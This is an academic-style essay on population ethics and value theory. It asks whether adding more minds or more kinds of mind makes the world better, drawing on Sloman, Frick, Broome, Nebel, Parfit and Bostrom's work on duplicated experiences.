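# Whether Creating More Minds, and More Kinds of Mind, Is Good in Itself

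## The question and the terms it needs

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and what makes one state of the world better than another. One of its questions is whether more minds, or more kinds of mind, make the world better apart from their usefulness. This question arises whenever people can affect who or what comes to exist, as when they have children, preserve a species or let it die out, and perhaps one day build machines that have experiences. Some philosophers think that good lives, or variety among lives, give us a positive reason to create new minds. Others hold what we can call the risk-only view, that the prospect of new minds gives us dangers to limit but no positive reason to create any.

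Any answer is part of an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Most axiologies use the concept of welfare, meaning how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. The total view, for instance, ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them.

### Minds, agents and the space of possible minds

A mind, as the term is used here, is a subject of experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that mind. An agent is a system that pursues goals based on how it represents the world, whether or not it has experiences. People are both. A chess program might be an agent in a limited sense without having any experiences, and a creature that felt warmth but wanted nothing would be a mind but not an agent.

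The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman observed that there is more than one sort of mind. Adults differ from infants, humans from chimpanzees and mice, and all of these from machines, which differ among themselves according to their programs. He proposed a space with many breaks in it, instead of a smooth continuum or "one major boundary between things with and without minds". Researchers would map this space by finding out what each kind of system can and cannot do.

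Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, later gave a reason for this. Words like "consciousness" and "emotion" refer to loose clusters of capacities, and different information-processing architectures support different clusters. Awareness in a flea, for example, is very different from awareness in a chimpanzee. Sloman would probably object to defining a mind as a subject of experience, because that draws a single line through the space of possible minds. But most arguments about the value of new minds concern beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, so some such line is hard to avoid, even if it turns out to be blurred.

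Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, took up Sloman's project and argued that the space of possible minds is infinite. Given a mind whose favourite number is N, we can copy it, change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this forever. The argument works if one differing fact is enough to make a different mind. But a billion minds that differ only in their favourite number would hardly be a billion kinds, so anyone who values variety needs to measure how different minds are as well as count them. Yampolskiy also identifies minds with suitably embodied intelligent programs, and treats consciousness as a further property that such a program may or may not have. His minds are therefore closer to agents than to subjects of experience, though not quite the same as agents, since he allows for minds with no final goals.

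*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan 2018) takes its title from Sloman and applies the phrase to the animals of this planet, extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that somebody might build. Shanahan then asks where in that space consciousness occurs. He tends to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness, and that aspects of consciousness that go together in humans could occur separately in other minds. For example, we can imagine a machine that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Shanahan (2024) adds that the less human-like a candidate is, the harder it becomes to say whether it is conscious. This is a serious practical difficulty, but we can still ask what a strange candidate would be worth if we knew it was a mind.

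Human minds take up very little of the space of possible minds. In the essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, draws all of humanity as a tiny dot and remarks that two artificial intelligences might be less alike than a person and a petunia. By his count, a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Some general claims still hold, such as that all minds have experiences, which is true by the definition above. But the count is a good reason to distrust any single verdict, hopeful or fearful, on "new minds" as a class.

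### Three worlds

Expanding the population of minds could mean adding more individuals, more kinds, or kinds that differ more from existing ones. Three imaginary worlds illustrate the differences between these meanings.

- World A contains a billion people with excellent lives.
- World B contains two billion people, all with lives just as excellent.
- World C contains the billion people of A and a billion minds of a new kind, each as well off as the people are.

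A and B contain the same kinds of mind but different numbers of minds. B and C have the same number of minds and the same total and average welfare, but they differ in variety, meaning how many kinds of mind there are and how different those kinds are. The comparison also has to assume that the two halves of C's population never meet, so they cannot teach, trade with, entertain or fight one another. Otherwise, someone might prefer C only because they think strange neighbours would be useful or interesting.

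On the total view, B and C are equally good and both are better than A. Someone with the neutrality intuition, the thought that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, does not think B is better than A. That intuition doesn't settle whether C is better than B. A person could consistently think that a second billion humans adds nothing but a billion minds of a new kind adds something, much as a second copy of a book adds nothing to the range of a library. A person could also care how many good lives there are but not what kinds of mind live them. Creating more minds and creating more kinds of mind therefore need separate arguments.

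C does not specify how different the new kind of mind is from ours. The minds in its second half might be humans who see one extra colour, or nothing like us. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) think the degree of difference matters. Other things equal, they would rather preserve a rodent species and a frog species than a rodent species and a marsupial species, because rodents and marsupials are more alike than rodents and frogs are.

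### Value for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates what "good in itself" means by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that helping satisfies their needs, which is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask why pleasure is good. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has value for its own sake. The things that lead to it have instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else.

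Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that philosophers often conflate two distinctions. The first is between ends and means. We value some things for their own sake (they have final value, or we treat them as if they did) and others for what they lead to. The second concerns the source of value. A thing has intrinsic value if its value lies in the thing itself, and extrinsic value if its value comes from something else. So the proper opposite of "instrumental" is "final", and a thing could be good as an end while owing its goodness to something outside it.

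Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but finds gaps in it. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is neither valuing it as an end nor valuing it for its effects. And penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it, so instrumental value cannot depend only on how we regard things.

The clearest cases of final value that is not intrinsic come from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*. They reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Their main example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and they also mention Napoleon's hat. Admirers of Napoleon may value the hat for its own sake, and not merely as a way of feeling close to him, yet they value it because he wore it. A perfect duplicate that he never wore would have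 the same internal properties but lack that value.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take a further example from earlier writers that bears on the question about minds. A thing might be valuable for its own sake because it is unique or rare, which depends on what else exists. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley pointed out that the post office could destroy the value of a rare stamp, without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. Similarly, if a mind were valuable because there was nothing else like it, copying it a million times would destroy that value without changing anything inside the original. Michael Zimmerman doubts that rarity gives a thing this kind of value. A stamp also has the relational property of helping people communicate, and nobody thinks that this makes it valuable for its own sake, so he asks why rarity should be different. For most purposes, the question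 about minds needs only the broad sense of "intrinsic value", which is value for its own sake. The stricter sense, value from internal properties alone, becomes important when we consider uniqueness and, later, variety.

A thing may be valuable without making the world better by existing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask whether we really think the world is a better place because Princess Diana's dress is in it. Perhaps we think only that someone who has the dress should preserve it, or that it would be bad if somebody wilfully destroyed it. Similarly, one can believe that every person alive is enormously valuable, and that killing any of them would be terrible, and still deny that adding more people would make the world better. An argument that minds are valuable therefore needs another premise to show that the world is better for having more of them.

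G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped much of this debate, proposed a thought experiment for finding out what is good in itself. We imagine the thing existing alone in the universe and ask whether its existence would be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought that clear reflection of this sort counts against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Moore found it absurd that a hedonist has to prefer a world of pleasure alone, with no knowledge, love or enjoyment of beauty, to a world that contains all of those and very slightly less pleasure.

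Worlds A, B and C are set up for this kind of test, since each is all that exists and has no later effects. But Moore's test can detect only value in the strict sense. If the hat were alone in the universe, it would have no connection to Napoleon, so the test misses any value that comes from that connection. The result also depends on whether one isolates a single mind or a whole population.

### Why variety belongs to groups

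No single mind is varied in the sense that B and C test. Baum and Owe observe that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a frog is, unless we treat it as a collection and ask about the microorganisms in its gut, but that it does make sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. They call such a collection a "group object" and say that diversity is intrinsic to it, as height and weight are intrinsic to individual things. A person may have a great variety of moods and interests, but that is variety within one mind, and C could have more variety than B even if every individual in it were rather monotonous.

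On Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's definition, a population can have strict intrinsic value because of its variety, even though variety consists of relations and strict intrinsic value is supposed to exclude relations. They count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties, so having four seats is an internal property of a car. The differences among a population's members are internal to the population in the same way. The population can therefore keep the value of its variety in isolation, though no member has any such value on its own.

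So how much variety a new mind adds depends on which minds already exist. The first mind of C's new kind would add variety to world A, but the same mind, with exactly the same inner life, would add little or nothing to C, where a billion like it already live. Its welfare is just as good for it in either world. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes things of ultimate concern, on whose behalf we have reasons to act, from things that contribute value to something larger. A mind can be both, since its happiness matters for the mind's own sake and its difference from other minds, if that matters, contributes to the value of the whole world.

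### Two versions of the risk-only view

The risk-only view rests on reasonable concerns, not simply on fear of the unfamiliar. New minds might suffer, or might harm or crowd out the minds already here. For example, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) note in *Nonhuman Value* that people can copy digital artefacts onto new hardware, so artificial voters could outnumber everyone else in any procedure that counted their views. But someone who sees only dangers in creating new minds might be making a claim about value or a claim about action.

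The claim about value is that new minds, however happy or unusual, add nothing positive to the world, so B is no better than A, and C is no better than B. Someone who accepts this can still care about minds once they exist, think that miserable lives make a world worse, and welcome new minds because they are useful.

Another possible ground for it, besides the neutrality intuition, is Korsgaard's argument in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) that goodness is a relation. On her view, whatever is good is good for someone, at least primarily a human being or animal, and this explains why it is good. She concludes that there are no impersonal goods and that aggregation, or adding up goods across individuals, makes no sense. If she is right, C's variety cannot make it better than B, because everybody is equally well off in both worlds and the two halves of C never meet,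 so the variety is not good for anybody. The step from A to B is harder to block, because the additional billion people have excellent lives, which are good for them. Rejecting aggregation rules out saying that B is better because its total is larger, but a defender of B might say instead that it is enough for each new life to be good for the person who lives it.

Korsgaard and her opponents agree that something can be good for someone and yet not be worth promoting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain, whose health may be good for him without being good. Korsgaard's example is an aspiring assassin, for whom a steely heart and a steady aim are good, although nobody need help him acquire them. The two sides disagree over whether anything can be good without being good for anyone. The value of having more kinds of mind depends on that question far more directly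 than the value of having more minds does.

The claim about action concedes more. Darwall, in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, recalls that Moore divided ethics into two questions, what ought to exist for its own sake and what we ought to do, and thought that the second reduces to the first. A defender of the risk-only view can reject this reduction, grant that C is the best of the three worlds, and deny that this ranking should guide anyone in deciding what to create. Owe and colleagues describe intrinsic value as something we may have to advance, increase, or respect, depending on the case. If minds call only for respect, their value bears on how we should treat existing minds but gives us no reason to make more. Baum and Owe report a similar argument from Joachim Boldt, who holds that our awe at the diversity of living things is a reason to protect it but not to produce new forms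 of life by biotechnology. Boldt thinks a sense of kinship with other living things could be a reason to do either.

The claim that creating new minds would be bad on balance is weaker than either version, and people who reject the risk-only view can accept it. Baum and Owe discuss an example from Mathieu Bouville that shows the difference. Women are a minority of prisoners, so a state could make its prisons more diverse by locking up more women, but it obviously should not. Bouville infers that diversity is not the only intrinsic value and may not be an important one. Baum and Owe agree that other considerations can outweigh diversity, but reply that this leaves open whether it has any value at all.

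A reason to create minds could likewise be real and still be outweighed in every actual case. Even a weak reason of this kind would refute the risk-only view about value, and no list of dangers can show that there isn't one. A government might be wise to forbid the creation of new kinds of mind for a century. It would give up whatever those minds might have been useful for and, if the risk-only view is false, something good in itself as well.

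## Whether adding good lives makes the world better

World B has everything that world A has, and a second billion people with excellent lives as well. The simplest argument that B is better has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good life contains something good for its own sake, such as happiness or love.
2. A world that gains something good for its own sake, and loses nothing, becomes better.
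3. So adding a good life makes the world better, if nobody loses by it.

The first premise is hard to deny, though people disagree about which things make a life good. Even Korsgaard could accept it, since a person's happiness is good for that person. But the argument then relies on the second premise to get from what is good for the new person to what makes the world better.

The second premise seems to fail for some values, though it sounds like a truism. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, gives the example of justice. We want people to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that they could. If adding justly treated people made a society more just, no society could be perfectly just, since someone could always add more. Frick thinks the same is true of freedom, equality and keeping promises. We have reason to realise these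 values among the people there are, but not to create more people in order to have more of them. So the argument depends on whether happiness is a value of this kind.

### The neutrality intuition

Jan Narveson wrote in the 1973 article "Moral Problems of Population", "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." This view is called the neutrality intuition. John Broome argued against it for years but admits that he still finds it attractive. In one of his examples, the people a safer road saves will have children and grandchildren, whose total welfare will far exceed their own. Counting these descendants would enormously increase the value of road safety, but in practice everyone ignores them.

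Philosophers often take the intuition to be common sense. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested it with American participants online in *Population ethical intuitions*. In one study, 157 people imagined a world of a million inhabitants whose lives were exactly neutral, at level 0 on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They rated how the world would change if it gained one person at +100, and also if it gained one person at −100, on a scale from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). On average, they rated adding the happy person 5.06 and adding the unhappy person 3.08. Both ratings are about equally far from the midpoint, so participants thought adding a happy person was roughly as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. They rated adding a person at level 0 at 4.23, which suggests a slight preference for adding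 people regardless of their happiness.

A second study, with 369 people, varied the size of the existing population. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world that already held 10 billion neutral people. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. The analysis excluded only seven people because they found a question senseless or could not answer it.

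These results count against the idea that most people are neutral, but they don't settle how people would compare A with B. In both studies, the happy newcomer was far better off than everyone else, so adding them raised the average as well as the total, whereas the second billion in world B are exactly as well off as the first. Caviola and colleagues describe a closer test, a 2017 survey by the economist Dean Spears. In it, 46% of participants ranked a larger population with excellent lives above a smaller one with equally excellent lives, though some participants were probably worried about overpopulation. In a further study by Caviola and colleagues, 402 people compared happy civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out any shortage of space or resources.

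Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the work for The Unjournal, is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality in general, because he expects their judgements to vary with the options they are given. David Reinstein, summing up the evaluations, calls the work a strong start that needs following up. The participants also judged how good certain worlds would be, not whether anyone has a reason to create people. Someone could think an extra happy person improves the world and still agree with Narveson about what we should be in favour of doing.

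### Whether anyone loses by never existing

A common defence of neutrality is that never existing is worse for no one. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, no child exists to be worse off for their decision. If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone, it seems to follow that adding a happy person cannot make the world better.

Jeff McMahan grants that existing isn't better for a person than never existing, since there would have been nobody for non-existence to be worse for. But a life can be good for the person who lives it, in the sense that the good in it outweighs the bad. McMahan calls this an existential benefit, as opposed to the ordinary benefits we give to people who exist anyway. If ordinary benefits matter morally, defenders of neutrality need to explain why existential ones do not.

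Defenders of neutrality also have to account for miserable lives. They argue that never existing would not be worse for a happy child. By the same reasoning, it would not be better for a child who would live in agony and then die, so their argument seems to leave us without a reason not to create that child. Almost everyone thinks there is a very strong reason not to. Philosophers call the combination of this judgement and neutrality about happy lives the Procreation Asymmetry. In terms of value, it means that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life does not make it better.

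Frick points out that we can't explain the asymmetry by saying that harms generally matter more than benefits. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem just as strong as our reasons against making an existing life miserable, whereas the reason to create a happy life seems to disappear altogether. Giving harms more weight than benefits would not make that reason disappear.

Other explanations restrict whose welfare counts. David Heyd counts only people who already exist, but then the future misery of the child in agony gives us no reason not to have it. Derek Parfit considered and rejected a second proposal, which counts everyone who ever actually lives. The miserable child would then count if we created it, and the happy child would not count if we didn't. But suppose we have to create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. If we create J, only J's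 suffering counts, so we should have created K, and if we create K, we should have created J for the same reason. The proposal therefore makes either choice wrong, although creating J is plainly the lesser evil.

Ben Bradley describes a third proposal without endorsing it. We could count everyone's misery, but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever we do. This gives the right answer about J and K, but it fails on what Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or wait and have a different, very happy one. Waiting would be no worse for her. Surely she has a reason to have the happier child, but each child's existence depends on her choice, so the proposal counts neither child's happiness.

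### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks these proposals fail because they change whose welfare matters instead of how it matters. On his view, people's welfare matters because people matter, and a person matters because of properties such as having interests and being able to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So although we can regret an existing person's lack of happiness, if we fail to create a happy person, there is nobody whose lack of happiness should concern us, a point Jonathan Bennett also made.

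Promises have a similar structure. I have a reason not to make a promise I will be unable to keep, but no reason to make one merely because I could keep it. Frick generalises this by treating the new person's welfare as a standard that applies to our actions only if the person exists. I have a moral reason to make sure that, if I create a person, their life is at least worth living. I can meet this requirement by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. If the child would be miserable no matter what I did, I can meet it only by creating nobody, so I have a reason not to have the child. If the child would be happy, both choices meet the requirement, and it gives me no reason to prefer one to the other. Frick adds a further requirement for the woman who can choose between two happy children, which is that if she is going to create someone, she has a reason to create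 the happier one.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, gives a shorter statement of the theory, which has drawn a good deal of criticism. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier accounts but still object to it. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies with promising and similar cases fail, and denies that "we should benefit people for their own sake" implies "we have no reason to create happy people". *Against Conditional Beneficence* contains the related objection that Frick confuses a reason's being about a particular individual with its depending on that individual's existence.

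The last objection seems right to me about where the theory is weakest, or at least where it needs the most support.

The two ideas that *Against Conditional Beneficence* separates are distinct in the case of the child in agony, because we refrain from creating that child for the child's own sake, and the child then never exists. Frick can reply that this is a reason to avoid an outcome in which the standard applies and we fail it. But he acknowledges that the notion of a standard is lopsided, since failing a standard counts against an outcome, while meeting it does not count in the outcome's favor. His theory therefore depends on his separate argument that the absence of a happy person is no cause for concern, a claim that people who believe in existential benefits will not accept.

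Pummer takes a middle position in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, the suffering in a new life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason, which can justify creating the life but never require us to. This explains why parents may have a child whose life will contain some suffering, as every life does, and why they do nothing wrong by having no children.

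Frick's theory is about reasons, so someone could accept all of it and still think that B is better than A. Michael Tooley holds a similar view, that a new happy life makes the world better but nobody has any reason to create one. Frick finds this combination unintelligible. He thinks that if an option makes the world better, there must be some reason to choose it, even if other reasons outweigh it. He concludes that adding a happy life does not make the world better. This commits him to neutrality as a claim about value, and Broome has a powerful objection to that claim.

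### Broome's objection

Suppose that a couple could have a daughter, Ann, whose life would go at level 5 or at level 8, or could have no child. Nobody else's welfare depends on what they choose. If adding a happy person is exactly neutral, then:

1. The world with Ann at 5 is exactly as good as the world without her.
2. The world with Ann at 8 is exactly as good as the world without her.
3. So the world with Ann at 5 is exactly as good as the world with Ann at 8.

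But the same people exist in both worlds with Ann, and the second is better for her and worse for nobody, which makes it better overall under the Pareto principle. So Ann at 8 is better than Ann at 5, which contradicts the third line.

A defender of neutrality might claim only that adding Ann makes the world no better, which leaves open that it makes the world worse. Frick shows that this weaker claim doesn't help if, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. The world without Ann is then at least as good as the world with Ann at 8, which is better than the world with Ann at 5. So adding her at 5 makes the world worse. We can show in the same way that adding her at 8 makes the world worse, by comparing it with adding her at 9, and so on. If there is no limit to how good a life can be, adding any happy person makes the world worse, which nobody sympathetic to Narveson wanted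 to claim.

Frick himself avoids the problem by letting the comparison between two outcomes depend on what other outcomes are available. He defines betterness in terms of the reasons we would have, under certain conditions, for choosing one outcome over the other, and those reasons can change with the options. This is natural enough for reasons but much stranger for value, because it is hard to see why the goodness of a world with Ann at 5 should depend on whether her parents could have had her at 8.

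### Reading "neutral" as "not comparable"

Another way out is to say that a world with Ann and a world without her are not precisely comparable, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Parfit compared Einstein and Bach, neither of whom was clearly the greater genius. If Bach had finished one more masterpiece, he would have been a slightly greater genius than he was, but still not clearly greater than Einstein. Similarly, a world with Ann at 8 can be better than one with Ann at 5, although neither is precisely comparable with a world without her. The contradiction disappears because two things that are not precisely comparable with a third need not be equal to each other.

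Nebel (2015) discusses a precise theory of this type, critical-band utilitarianism, in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*. We choose a range of welfare levels, say from 0 to 10. For each level *c* in the range, we subtract *c* from every person's welfare and add up the results. One population is at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as great for every *c*. Adding Ann, whose welfare is 5, raises the sum if *c* is 0 and lowers it if *c* is 10, so the worlds with and without her are not precisely comparable.

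The difficulty arises when adding a person also changes something else. Suppose Ben is the only person in the world, with a welfare level of 50, and having Ann would lower it to 47.

- Without Ann, the sum is 50 − *c*.
- With Ann at 5 and Ben at 47, the sum is 52 − 2*c*.

If *c* is 0, the sums are 50 without Ann and 52 with her, so the world with Ann has the higher sum. If *c* is 10, they are 40 and 32, so it has the lower one. The theory therefore does not rank the world with Ann as worse, even though Ben has lost 3 and that loss alone would have made the world worse. Adding Ann was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled a real loss. Adding her can also cancel a gain. If having Ann raised Ben to 53, the theory would not rank the world with both of them as better, because at *c* = 10 its sum would be 38, compared with 40 without her.

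Enough new people can cancel a loss of any size. Eleven new people at level 5 are enough to cancel a fall in Ben's welfare from 50 to 0. Nebel notes that, on this theory, for any number of excellent lives there is a larger number of mediocre lives that would be no worse. Someone who is neutral about making happy people presumably wants extra people not to affect such comparisons, and certainly doesn't want them to make up for ruining existing people's lives.

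Broome also objects that this use of incomparability is ad hoc. Incomparability makes sense when different values conflict, as for Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting in the war and staying with his mother. But a world with one more happy person contains more of the same value. Nebel agrees, and proposes that two options can be imprecisely equal only if each is better than the other in some way. It is hard to find any way in which adding a good life makes things worse.

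These difficulties are a good reason to give up neutrality as a claim about value, at least for very good lives. Broome concludes that there is a single, though vague, level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a person whose lifetime welfare is above that level makes the world better.

### Four axiologies and the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest replacement for neutrality is the total view, on which the value of a population is *N* × *Q*, where *N* is the number of people and *Q* is their average welfare. World B has twice the total welfare of world A, so it is twice as good. But the total view also implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion people at level 80 have a total welfare of 800 billion, while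 a trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though Henry Sidgwick had noticed it in the nineteenth century.

The main alternatives avoid it by changing the formula. On the average view, the value of a population is *Q*. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount *α* from each person's welfare before adding the results, so the value is *N* × (*Q* − *α*). Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) developed, multiply *Q* by a function of *N* that rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. They resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

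The table's figures are based on an "excellent" level of 80 and a critical level of 10. The figures for the variable-value view are based on *N* / (*N* + 1 billion), as an example of a function with a ceiling.

| View | World A (1 billion at 80) | World B (2 billion at 80) | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 160 billion | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
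| Average | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Critical-level | 70 billion | 140 billion | 700 billion | −9,000 billion |
| Variable-value | 40 | 53.3 | 72.7 | just under 1 |

A and B are equally good on the average view, and B is better on the other three. Two of those three avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so someone can prefer B to A without also preferring the trillion barely good lives. On the variable-value view, though, extra lives add less value as the population grows. In this example, the second billion adds 13.3 units of value, and a third would add only 6.7.

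Each alternative has its own awkward consequences. On the average view, a world of ten people in extreme misery becomes better if we add an eleventh who is slightly less miserable. Surprisingly, many participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues judged it preferable to add suffering people in cases like this, although their preference for higher total welfare grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

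The average view also implies that creating miserable people can be better than creating happy ones, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. If ten people live at 80, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 71.8, while adding ten people at 60 lowers it to 70. Critical-level views have the same problem. With a critical level of 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the value of the world by 20, but adding ten people at 5, whose lives are all worth living, lowers it by 50. Variable-value views share much of the average view's problem when the existing population is large.

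Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They can argue that we are bad at imagining a trillion of anything, and that we picture lives at level 1 as bad even though they are good by definition. These are fair reasons to trust the intuition against the conclusion less, but they do not show that it is wrong.

Another argument for the conclusion does not assume the total view. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, considers the principle that enough additional people can always outweigh a slight drop in everyone's welfare. If we start with ten billion people at welfare level 80, the principle implies that some larger population at 79 is better, that some still larger population at 78 is better than that, and so on down to an enormous population at level 1. If "better than" is transitive, the last population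 is better than the first.

Late in his life, Parfit replied that the populations at each step are only imprecisely equal in value, as Einstein and Bach are in greatness. Imprecise equality isn't transitive, so a series of such steps can end in a clearly worse population. He thought the loss of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love, made the comparisons imprecise. Arrhenius thinks this reply might work if those things disappear as the quality of life falls. But the people at level 1 could have the same art and love as the people at level 80, along with much more pain.

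### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit found another route to the Repugnant Conclusion, which begins with the addition of good lives. The following version uses Nebel's welfare levels and three populations:

- **E:** ten billion people at level 100.
- **E+:** the same ten billion people at 100, and another 990 billion at level 1.
- **Z:** a trillion people, all at level 2.

The paradox takes three steps. First, E+ seems at least as good as E, because the original people are just as well off and the new people all have lives worth living. Second, Z seems better than E+, because it has the same number of people, but everyone is equally well off and the total is higher, at 2,000 billion against 1,990 billion. Third, if both judgments are right, Z must be better than E. Yet in Z nobody's life is more than barely worth living, and most people think Z is much worse than E.

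We have to reject one of the first two steps or accept the conclusion. On the total view, we accept the conclusion. On the average, critical-level and variable-value views in the table, the first step is false because adding 990 billion people at level 1 makes the world worse. If adding them is exactly neutral, the first step is still true, since E+ is then exactly as good as E. If "neutral" instead means "not comparable", the first step is false because E+ is neither worse than E nor at least as good.

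Arrhenius makes the first step harder to reject by supposing that adding the 990 billion people also raises the original ten billion from 100 to 101. It seems very hard to deny that this is an improvement, since everyone already there gains and everyone added has a life worth living. But it isn't one under critical-band utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 10, because the added people cancel the gain, just as Ann cancelled Ben's.

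Frick avoids the paradox by again letting the ranking of two populations depend on which others are available. The Saturation View, which rewards variety, avoids it in a different way. Arrhenius and others have proved a series of impossibility theorems showing that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems compelling in population ethics, so every way of avoiding the paradox violates at least one of them. An objection to one axiology therefore carries little weight until we know which conditions its rivals violate.

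The paradox challenges the general form of the argument from good lives. Anyone who thinks that adding any life worth living improves the world accepts the first step, and then needs only a modest preference for equality and higher totals to reach Z. A critical-level theorist can avoid Z by denying that adding lives at level 1 improves the world. That theorist can still agree that B is better than A, because the extra people in world B live at level 80, as well as anyone else does.

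## Counting minds and measuring how much they differ

The total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all start from a known number of people. This rarely causes trouble with humans, because each of us has one body and one stream of experience, and nobody is an exact copy of anyone else. Other minds might be harder to count. If people could copy, merge or split them, we would need a way to count them before we could say that one world has more minds than another. To compare the variety of minds in each world, we would also need a way to measure how different two minds are.

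### Exact copies

Suppose two brains are physically identical, and either would have experiences if it existed alone. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many streams of experience there are. There are two streams that feel exactly alike under the thesis he calls Duplication, but only one, with both brains underlying it, under its negation, Unification. Whether there are two people is a separate question, since one person could perhaps have two identical experiences at once.

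Suppose a computer program has the experiences of a happy mind with a welfare level of 80. Somebody runs it on a thousand computers in identical virtual surroundings, so every copy always sees and thinks the same things. If Duplication is true, there are a thousand streams of experience, and their total welfare is 80,000. If Unification is true, there is only one stream, with a total of 80, so making the other 999 copies added nothing and switching them off would lose nothing. The average is 80 either way, provided there are no other minds in the world. The copies add no variety under either thesis, since they are all one kind of mind.

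Unification makes a difference only to exact copies. If one copy notices a bird that the others miss, its experience is separate from then on. So world B contains more experience than world A even if Unification is true, because B's second billion are new people. If they were exact replicas of the first billion and lived exactly the same lives, Unification would imply that A and B contain the same experiences.

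Bostrom's main argument against Unification starts with someone who is thinking of copying a brain in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no hedonistic reason not to make it. Similarly, torturing a person would add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. Bostrom thinks there may well be such copies, because cosmological data suggest that the universe is infinite. In an infinite universe, chance processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any experience, and Bostrom finds it much more plausible that we can.

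In a reply on a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called this last step "wishful thinking". The complaint has some force, since a thesis that would make ethics pointless could still be true. But Bostrom thinks the dispute might be merely verbal if it had no consequences for ethics or for how we learn from evidence, and that those consequences are part of what Duplication means. So he doesn't treat the number of experiences as a fact we could establish first and then apply to ethics. This answers the complaint, but if we count two experiences partly because two pains seem worse than one, we can't then use the count as independent evidence that two pains are worse than one, or that two identical happy minds are better than one.

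Another of his arguments is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread their instruments. If the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin, nearly all observers who measure it will see about 2.7 and a few will see 3.1, which is why seeing 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7. But if Unification is true, each precise experience occurs only once, however many brains are in the relevant state. There are presumably as many precise ways of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7, so neither reading would be more common than the other, and seeing 2.7 would not be evidence of the temperature.

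It would also be odd if our having experiences depended on brains in distant galaxies. Bostrom points out that, if Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you and your duplicate lying unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this doesn't count against Duplication, because there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put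 and exchanged their matter.

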